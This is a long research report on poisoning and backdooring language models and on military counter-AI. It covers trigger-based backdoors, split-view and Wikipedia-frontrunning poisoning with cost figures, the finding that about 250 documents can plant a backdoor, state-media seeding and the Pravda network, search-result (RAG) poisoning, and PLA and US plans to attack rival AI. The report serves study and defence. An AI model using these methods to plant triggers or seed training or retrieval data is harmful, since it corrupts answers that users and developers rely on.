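To plant a backdoor, an attacker publishes documents in which a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, always comes just before the same behaviour. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to connect the two. The attacker then has to get the trigger into something the trained model reads, such as a report an analyst asks it to summarise.

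A state can instead promote a narrative by repeating a claim across thousands of pages. If developers train a model on those pages, it may present the claim as common knowledge. This requires no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the claim in reply.

Many chatbots run live web searches while they work on an answer, and the software adds what it finds to the model's input, as it did with the article about harbour fees in the earlier example. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A false page can affect answers soon after it appears, without any training or change to the model's weights.

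| | Backdoor | Seeded narrative | Page found by live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker publishes | Documents that pair a trigger with a behaviour | Many pages that repeat a claim | A page that ranks well for certain questions |
| When it takes effect | After the next training run | After the next training run | Once a search engine lists the page |
| Which answers it changes | Those where the input contains the trigger | Those on the subject of the claim | Those where the search finds the page |
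| How to undo it | Retrain or replace the model | Retrain or replace the model | Block the page |

A model keeps whatever it learned in training, even on a classified network with no outside connection, where it can't look up a page that someone planted yesterday. An intelligence service can block a website in minutes, but to remove a falsehood from a commercial model it would have to ask the developer, who might not know how.

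### Getting planted material into a training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get poisoned material into the data. They found two methods, both of which rely on a page changing after somebody checks it and before somebody copies it.

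Carlini and colleagues called one method split-view poisoning. It works on large collections of captioned pictures, whose maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Each developer then downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites have since closed, and anyone can buy an expired domain name and put a different picture at the old address. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 408 million pictures.

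An attacker may need far fewer pictures. The researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the collection, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a version of CLIP on the result. They succeeded 60% of the time when they tried to make the model mislabel a particular picture, and more than 90% of the time when they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent. They left the captions unchanged, as an outsider would have to.

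The other method, frontrunning, exploits the fact that developers get Wikipedia text from official snapshots, not the live site. At the time, the snapshot program started on fixed dates and worked through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker could insert a false statement just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep it even if volunteers removed it from the site an hour later.

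Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of articles in the English Wikipedia snapshot. The rates for other languages were generally higher, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias are more predictable. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these rates. But a state that cares about one port or one weapon would have little reason to alter millions of articles.

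Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten picture collections they had studied. Six collections now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. The researchers also added a fingerprint check to the program that most people use to download such collections. They suggested that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order or hold back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to review them. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

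The paper's fix for pictures, checking each one against a fingerprint, also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A developer who insists on a match would lose most of the collection. Three collections released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. So disclosure helped some maintainers, but not everyone changed how they publish data.

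The researchers had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. Nobody has a trusted original of the whole web to compare the archive with.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data would be an enormous amount of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

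"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 models, trained from scratch in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

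A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 documents make up about one in 620,000 training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. A government could write that many, but one person could write 250 in a weekend.

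Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after the team poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuning experiment may be closer to the military case, since contractors adapt public models with much smaller datasets, which an infiltrator could tamper with more easily than the whole web.

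The study did not show that a state could put a useful backdoor in a commercial model. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker, because the user sees at once that something is wrong. A rival would prefer a model that leaves tankers out of a summary or an agent that sends a file to an outsider, but the study did not test how many documents such behaviour would take. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In their own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

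They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the filters that developers use to remove junk and duplicates. Those filters would probably easily catch hundreds of pages with the same odd string followed by nonsense, but they might miss hundreds of dull, readable pages.

The public version of Gemini would probably have the same backdoor as the version on GenAI.mil, so an attacker could try the trigger on the public one to see whether the attack had worked. But the attacker would have to wait for a new model, and the planted pages might end up in the training data for the attacker's own models, since Chinese and Russian developers also train on web data.

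Souly and colleagues argued that publishing their result would help defenders more than attackers, partly because the attacker has to plant the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. They released no code or poisoned data. Their argument is stronger for companies that hold the training data than for an army that buys the finished model. The army can only scan the model for backdoors, and such scans have had mixed success, as described above.

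### What models have already absorbed from state media

Evidence about triggers does not show that 250 articles can make a model repeat a story as fact. A trigger can be a string that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. But a claim about a war has to compete with everything else people have written about that war.

The best evidence on narratives comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected news articles that followed government scripts, along with articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set built largely from web archives. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and some 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents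 that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the completed phrases were in their training data.

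To test the effect, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democratic country.

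The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing. Commercial models showed a matching pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese-language answers more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. They showed no preference on other subjects. An American analyst who questions a model in English should therefore get less of the slant than one who works in Chinese, but probably still some.

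These models were old by the time the paper came out. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models, which completed state-media phrases much more often. They still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less free the press, the more a model's answers in the local language favoured the government compared with its answers in English. The correlation was very strong (−0.89), but a comparison between countries cannot prove that the media caused the difference.

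None of this required anyone to attack a model. Beijing writes scripts for newspapers to influence Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues think the effect on AI has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose.

Other governments have a similar, mostly accidental presence. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media made up only 0.19% of the English web pages in a major training set in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of the state media pages that year, up from 39% in 2013. The latest jump came largely because independent broadcasters had blocked the programs that collect pages for AI companies, while the controlled outlets mostly had not. Russia accounted for 8.3 million English pages over the whole period and China for 2.4 million. The United States had more than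 either, and the database the researchers used now classes Voice of America as state-controlled.

State media supplied a far higher share of the pages in some languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. A government could most easily influence what models learn in a language where few other people publish. An intelligence service might rely on AI most in those same languages, because it has few staff who can read them.

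### The Pravda network

The campaign that people most often cite as deliberate poisoning is the Russian Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators and republish it in dozens of languages. The network began in April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, identified it in 2024 and traced its administration to a company in occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year.

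Hardly anyone reads these sites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the real audience was probably AI, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". A speech that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, gave to Russian officials in January 2025 offers some support for this. He told them that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

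A website without readers can have a more ordinary explanation than an attempt to poison training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Publishing millions of articles can impress superiors even if no person or model reads them.

The network's pages have reached places where models could access them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the sites in Wikipedia's sources, in notes that X users attach to posts, and in chatbots' answers. Wikipedia matters most for training, since a claim repeated there could get into a training set even if the developer had blocked every Pravda site.

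### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test that April and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim.

Much of the gap comes from how the two studies worded their questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the style of somebody trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, with an explanation and sources. For example, they asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots went along with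 the false premise.

The two studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up chatbots that repeated a claim with chatbots that flagged it as false. This seems somewhat unfair, because NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that refuted a claim, but the cautious answers could account for part of the difference in their results.

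When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots it tested said they had, so loaded questions do not fully explain its result. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the problem, because it launched a service to protect AI companies from such propaganda when it released the audit. That is a reason to check its methods, which it described only in part, but not to ignore the result.

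The two audits differ much less on how often chatbots cited the network. Chatbots linked to Pravda articles in 12% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8% of those in Alyukov and colleagues' audit. In the second audit, the rate varied widely by product. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network, Grok did so in 6 of its 104 answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 28, or 27% of its answers. Yet Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims. Evidently, a chatbot can repeat Russian disinformation without citing Pravda, and an answer that cites Pravda does not always repeat disinformation.

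Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds almost nothing but Pravda. None of their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced a link to Pravda. All the links came from NewsGuard's questions and from narrow ones about supposed laboratories in Armenia or dead NATO generals in Sumy.

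They take this as evidence against grooming, and add that a campaign meant to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. This argument isn't conclusive. If copying costs almost nothing, the network can fill voids by publishing everything, without having to find them first. Their finding does show that the network has little power over subjects that other people write about.

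The results of later audits look even more contradictory. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the think tank Demos of claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models and only topics where the Index had found a data void. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), the largest audit, describes a system that automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

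| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, some in loaded questions | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral questions on false claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, 2026 | Claims from one Russian front organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70% and 71% for the two models |
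| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general news on Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10%, and lower still for general news |

The rates vary fairly closely with the subjects chosen. GDI chose topics on which a chatbot would find little except Russian material, and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Greene and Shapiro included many subjects that the world's press has covered for years, so their figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user will see. In Demos's study, another 31% of answers used the organisation's claims without attribution, so a stricter or looser definition could change that result a great deal.

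Unlike an ordinary user, an intelligence analyst may ask about a particular depot, a local commander or a rumour from a small town, and a void is most likely on these subjects. The low average rates could therefore be misleading for her work, although she may also have satellite pictures and intercepted messages to check the answers against.

These audits also provide little evidence about training, because they mostly tested chatbots as the public uses them, with live search available. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot supported the effigy story with an article dated 20 February 2025, only weeks before the results came out. A company is unlikely to have trained and released a model on that article so quickly, so the chatbot must have looked it up. NewsGuard describes the network's target as "retrieved data", though it also warns about training. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing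 false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots find it. An auditor would have to ask the same questions with search switched off to measure what the models had learned.

Search alone can strongly affect a model's answers. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. Articles the state had published in English for foreigners had the strongest effect.

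There is less evidence of deliberate campaigns by other countries. Greene and Shapiro are working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, to measure how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives about Taiwan's election. High rates would not by themselves show that Beijing had aimed its material at AI, for the same reason that Waight and colleagues' results do not.

### Did the campaigns use published research?

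Nothing public shows that the Pravda network or Chinese state media took their methods from research on poisoning. In Pravda's case, the dates make a link less likely. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Carlini and colleagues' paper appeared, and Dougan gave his speech nine months before Souly and colleagues published theirs. The dates don't rule out a link, though, because earlier papers on poisoning existed and the operators could have repurposed the network later.

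The network's methods are a better clue. Viginum found that it used search engine optimisation, which means using tricks to make pages rank higher in search results. Marketers were doing this long before language models existed. Republishing one story through many apparently independent outlets is an even older propaganda technique. Dougan advised officials to spread the same message through diverse sources, and people can work out without a technical paper that a model trained on Western news will sound Western. Nobody who has studied the network describes it using triggers, buying expired domains from a dataset's list, or timing edits to Wikipedia's snapshots.

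Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their split-view attack. They searched two picture collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only suspicious case they found was a speculator showing advertisements. This is reassuring about those two collections as they stood in 2022, but it doesn't cover text or what states have done since the paper came out.

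Some of the methods in these papers would leave traces that older propaganda does not, because they involve steps that ordinary propagandists have no reason to take. Somebody using the Wikipedia method would edit each article minutes before the snapshot program reached it, and the public editing history would show the pattern. A backdoor would require a few hundred pages that share a rare string and the same continuation, spread across otherwise unconnected sites. An operator who had studied how companies collect data might also show one version of a page to their crawlers and another to human visitors.

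Even then, an attacker could have worked the method out independently, as a second team did with a method for stealing model weights from OpenAI. Contracts, internal messages or test results that mention a particular paper would be stronger evidence, but these usually become public only through leaks, defectors or court cases. The AI companies are best placed to look for the other traces because they keep copies of their training data. The Pentagon would have to ask them to search, or require it in its contracts.

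## What are rival militaries doing to attack each other's AI?

For years, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published articles about attacking enemy AI. American officers and research agencies also write openly about attacking rival systems. Most of this material is plans and proposals, so it is easier to learn what each side wants to do than what it has done.

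### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, the official newspaper PLA Daily described how to fight an enemy that relies on AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises the scheme, which has three targets and recommends hitting all of them at once:

| Target | Methods | What they act on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings or emitters that make one vehicle resemble another | The sensors and the data the model receives |
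| Algorithms | Crafted inputs, logic tricks and interference with "reward" signals | The model itself |
| Computing power | Physical and cyber attacks on data centres and links, and electromagnetic noise that ties up computers | The equipment that runs the model |

A reward is the score that measures how well a system is doing while it learns by trial and error. To interfere with the reward, an attacker would normally have to get access to the system during training, or find one that keeps learning in the field.

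Published research is much more useful for some of these methods than for others. Crafted inputs and corrupted training examples are the main subjects of adversarial machine learning. Firing a missile at a data centre requires no machine-learning research. Armies used coatings and decoys long before AI, though research on machine vision might improve them.

The article was probably "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare", by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, published on 20 May. ("Intelligentized" is the PLA's term for warfare that relies on AI.) According to Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li expect the United States to depend heavily on AI and call for asymmetric ways to disrupt an enemy's algorithms and decisions. The article was one of seven in PLA Daily on data that month. Others dealt with the PLA's own difficulties, including incompatible equipment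 and officers who trust intuition more than data.

The ideas behind the scheme had already appeared in February 2020, when an article in PLA Daily (2020) urged the PLA to build its own advantage in data, computing power and algorithms, the three things the later scheme attacks. That May, another article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile against "toxic data", and added that breaking into and sabotaging enemy systems is normal in war. The article was listing the general risks of military AI, not recommending an operation.

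A third article, in PLA Daily (2021), compared data deception with the Allies' deception before D-Day, when they sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. The writer predicted that such deception would target machines as well as people as weapons became able to identify and attack targets by themselves. The writer's advice was defensive, telling readers to collect data from several sources and check it repeatedly.

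These articles may not amount to doctrine. The 2020 and 2021 pieces appeared on a page for military debate, and *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA has not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. But an official military newspaper probably would not keep returning to the subject if senior officers thought it unimportant. Lyle Goldstein of Brown University, quoted in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), thinks the PLA has been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". He calls the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan, which would fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, wake-up calls for the PLA.

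### Exercises and products

Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red Force's artillery. Many of the targets were dummy guns and what the Red commander called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Firing revealed the positions of Blue's own guns. By the time the controllers stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half of its fire units.

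The exercise shows that the PLA practises deception against a force that uses AI. The Red commander didn't need to know anything about Blue's model. The exercise doesn't show how much the AI contributed to Blue's defeat, because human analysts with the same sensor data might also have mistaken the dummies for guns. To find out, the PLA would have to repeat the exercise with people choosing the targets unaided.

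Other training teaches troops to see through deception. In August 2023, pilots in a Chinese air force drone regiment had to tell real targets from fake ones in drills. A 2024 Chinese study examined how an underwater drone could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. PLA Daily has also recommended war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice from an AI. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes a later PLA Daily article, which warned that models may change the facts to suit a user's biases. An enemy could exploit that tendency by feeding a commander's system evidence for what the commander already believes.

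Chinese companies advertise products that fit parts of the scheme. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss makes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics offers equipment that generates false radar targets. These products deceive or overload sensors, whether a person or a model studies the results.

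A smaller group of products deals with models directly. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases designed to fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. Tencent Cloud has a red-team service for large models, and Qi'anxin sells tools that simulate attacks and monitor for tampering. The companies market all of these products as defensive. As Defense One notes, the same tools also develop skills for attacking an opponent's algorithms, but so do the American contests and test collections described earlier. The advertising also does not show that the PLA has bought any of these products.

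In January 2026, People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on electronic warfare that still dealt mostly with decoys and signals. According to a summary by Chinascope, its countermeasures against AI-powered electronic warfare included rapid frequency changes, backup communication links and AI-generated decoys. None of these requires attacking an AI model.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

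Procurement records are a useful check on newspaper articles, because a military that is serious about a method eventually has to pay someone to develop it. *Harnessed Lightning*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020, selected from about 21,000 published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies.

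Fedasiuk, one of the study's three authors, summarised the results in an opinion article, *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*. According to the article, many of the projects aimed to weaken the networks that connect American forces. Dozens involved AI for electronic warfare, such as radar jamming that adapts to its target. Others used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. These projects mostly use AI as a weapon rather than target it. For example, a jammer that uses AI to choose its frequencies can attack a radio link that has no AI in it.

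Fedasiuk found more interest in attacking AI in PLA officers' writing. The officers often described the US military as vulnerable to data poisoning, and called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of its plan to link sensors and commanders across all its forces. But he mentions no contract for poisoning American data. He also reports that, despite the officers' concern about data, none of the public contracts focused on secure datasets or resilient networks for the PLA itself.

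A newer CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers requests to suppliers instead of signed contracts. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the requests with a language model and then read a large subset themselves. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas rather than buying major systems.

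Several requests concern deception or disruption. One was for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages and put people's faces into fabricated scenes. Others were for tools to interfere with satellite signals and a library of algorithms for jamming communications. The PLA also wanted help detecting deepfakes and recognising camouflaged people. A request for AI tools to detect "cyber backdoors" appears among ordinary network-security tasks, so the term probably means hidden ways into a computer system rather than triggers planted in a model.

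The study describes no request for adversarial examples, poisoned training data or any other way of attacking an AI model. Secrecy is an obvious explanation, since the collection contains no classified documents. But the PLA publicly requested other sensitive things, including offensive cyber tools and algorithms for tracking satellites. If it had wanted many outside companies to develop attacks on AI models, the collection would probably contain some sign of this.

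The study's design also made some counter-AI projects easy to miss. Probasco and colleagues counted a request as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous systems. A camouflage net made to fool an enemy's AI might not qualify, because the net contains no AI. They also left most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, and described themes without listing every request. The collection ends in December 2024, five months before PLA Daily set out its three targets, so it would not include any requests the article prompted.

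Public documents also cannot show what happened after a request, so Probasco and colleagues do not know which proposals led to working systems or how well those systems performed. This limit applies whether a request would worry American planners or reassure them.

### China's own systems as targets

The requests do show that the PLA is building systems an enemy could try to attack. Some of the planned systems would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict political events and advise commanders. Recorded Future (2025) describes a patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on open sources, along with information from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. Americans or Taiwanese could write some of the open material that such systems read, as a foreign navy could write the article about harbour fees in the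 earlier example.

Chinese defence experts know about this weakness. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. The experts worried that adversarial examples could deceive neural networks, that an enemy could contaminate training data, and that intruders could tamper with algorithms. Some feared that false targets and camouflage would fool Chinese sensors. They also used the phrase "Achilles' heel", but to describe the vulnerability of AI systems in general to specialised attacks.

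These authors may not know about the PLA's secret work, and Bresnick warns that censorship could have affected what they published. But censors would be more likely to remove complaints about Chinese weaknesses than to add them, so the articles are fairly good evidence that people in China's defence establishment see counter-AI as a threat to their own side.

### American plans

Some Americans have proposed attacking Chinese AI, as PLA writers propose attacking American AI. Fedasiuk recommended more spending on "adversarial AI research that exploits Chinese system vulnerabilities". Probasco and colleagues recommended investing in deception against Chinese surveillance, which could mean either decoys or attacks on models.

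The most detailed proposal is the Lieber Institute article on data poisoning, by Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer. Conti wants the United States to corrupt rivals' training data covertly and in peacetime, before their models reach the battlefield. He argues that Title 50, the part of the US Code that covers covert action, already allows this if the president approves the operation in a formal finding and the government notifies Congress.

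Conti considers recruiting an engineer on the other side the surest way to poison its AI, though also the hardest and riskiest. An agent could also work at a laboratory, at a military contractor or wherever training data is stored. Published papers on poisoning would help such an agent decide what to insert, and perhaps how to avoid detection, but they would be of little use in recruiting the agent, which is probably harder.

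He acknowledges that corrupted data might only make misidentification somewhat more likely. He also acknowledges that China could blame the United States if a Chinese weapon trained on such data killed civilians, so he suggests triggers that work only in clearly military situations. The United States is also exposed to retaliation, he notes, because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data.

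An enemy might also keep using a poisoned system. Conti replies that doubt alone would do damage, because commanders who distrust their AI hesitate or return to slower methods. The Chinese articles that Bresnick studied suggest that some of this distrust already exists, but the PLA has still published thousands of requests for AI.

Conti was giving his own opinion, not official policy. His article is no stronger evidence of an American poisoning programme than a PLA Daily article is of a Chinese one. It is arguably weaker, because PLA Daily is an official newspaper, while the Lieber Institute says it does not endorse what it publishes.

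SABER is better evidence of official interest. When a prospective bidder asked whether the programme covered ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that they were "certainly within scope". When another asked about defence, DARPA replied that it was interested in using SABER to assess vulnerabilities, but not in defence. The red team will give feedback to the operators of the systems it attacks, but the programme does not include making those systems more robust.

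SABER's test targets are an American ground vehicle and an American drone, and a red team needs working attacks to find weaknesses, so developing attacks doesn't make SABER a weapons programme. But one of its main products will be a reusable set of attack tools, and DARPA also plans to test how hard the attacks are to notice. If an attack also worked on a Chinese drone with a similar recognition model, American forces could presumably use it.

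The programme will also test poisoned data. One bidder asked whether the other team was guaranteed to retrain its model on data the red team had corrupted, and DARPA would not promise that. A real attacker would face the same uncertainty, because poisoned data has no effect unless the enemy trains on it.

SABER is a funded programme to attack battlefield AI under realistic conditions. The Chinese articles, advertisements and procurement requests described above describe no equivalent. This may be due more to American openness than to a lack of Chinese effort, because DARPA answers bidders' questions in public, while the PLA could easily assign such work to its own laboratories.

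### Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan

The evidence about Russia consists of actions rather than published plans, namely the striped trucks and a Russian-speaking group's theft of the development kit for a drone vision system. The thieves may have wanted to copy the product or find its suppliers rather than attack it. Ukraine is expected to respond to the stripes by retraining its models, which would be a defence rather than an attack on Russian AI.

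Interest in poisoning extends beyond the two largest powers. In the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張 (Chang), in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, describes Chinese decision systems that fill gaps in what the PLA can see. He fears that they could predict where Taiwan's navy has hidden its forces, and recommends developing ways to pollute their data and trick them with deceptive manoeuvres. Like Conti's, this is a proposal in a professional journal.

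### Has anyone confirmed an attack on a military AI model?

A confirmed case would need evidence that somebody deliberately attacked a model in real military use, and that the attack, not bad light or poor training, caused the model to fail. The best-known candidates each lack something:

| Case | Deliberate deception or attack? | Military AI in real use? | Effect on the model confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
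| Russia's striped trucks | Yes | Yes, on Ukrainian drones | No |
| Decoys at Zhurihe | Yes | No, an exercise | Partly, but the sensors were fooled too |
| Theft of the drone vision kit | Yes, but as espionage | Unknown | No |
| Pravda network | Disputed | No, public chatbots | Partly, mostly through live search |

The striped trucks come closest. Ukraine could use footage from the drones and the output of their models to compare how often the models detected striped and plain trucks under similar conditions, but nobody has published such a comparison.

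PLA-affiliated authors quoted by Bresnick also cited a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to illustrate the danger. The attack shows that intruders can reach military computers, but because remote pilots flew those drones, it doesn't show that intruders can fool a military AI model.

This record is consistent with DARPA's statement in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA knows more than the public does, but it may not know about every secret operation, and it was arguing for a new programme to fill the gap.

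The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. Soldiers, journalists and satellites constantly photograph vehicles in Ukraine, so an army that covered many of its vehicles in crafted patterns would have trouble hiding the patterns. Observers might still be unable to tell a computer-designed pattern from ordinary painted camouflage. A scarcity of pictures showing crafted patterns would be reasonable evidence that no army there relies heavily on them.

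The absence of public reports is much weaker evidence that no one has used poisoning, backdoors or planted instructions, because the public record would look much the same whether there had been no such attacks or several. An attacker has good reason to keep quiet, since a victim who learned of the attack could retrain the model or block the source. The victim may mistake the failure for an ordinary error, or discover the attack and hide it. If the American government adopted Conti's proposal, it would conceal its role in the operation.

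### Do military authors use open research?

Chinese military writers clearly know the main ideas of the open literature. The 2024 PLA study described by Defense One and the articles in Bresnick's collection use many of the same terms as researchers elsewhere. The writers could have learned these terms from Chinese papers, foreign papers, textbooks or news reports, so the shared terms are not evidence of any particular source.

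The procurement requests are more direct evidence that the PLA follows foreign research. Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI tools to collect and combine open-source text on subjects including technological trends, foreign laboratory research and think-tank reports. Other requests sought automatic translation from English. The requests do not mention adversarial machine learning in particular, but a system that monitors foreign laboratories could cover it with almost no extra work.

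RAND's tests of published attacks and Bastian's plans for his red team both draw openly on the research literature. If American military researchers find published papers useful, Chinese researchers probably do too.

The reference lists of Chinese military journal articles would be a much better place to look for proof than newspaper articles, which rarely list their sources. A researcher could count how often journal articles on counter-AI cite particular attack papers, and check whether the articles' authors work for PLA units, defence companies or civilian universities. Neither Bresnick nor Probasco and colleagues set out to do this, so their results cannot show that such citations are rare.

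A citation would also prove fairly little by itself. Researchers often cite well-known papers in an introduction without using the method, and they may cite an attack because they want to defend against it. Stronger evidence would be a PLA paper that reproduces a published attack, adapts it to a model of an American system and tests it on military sensor data. The PLA would have good reason to classify such a paper, particularly if the attack worked.

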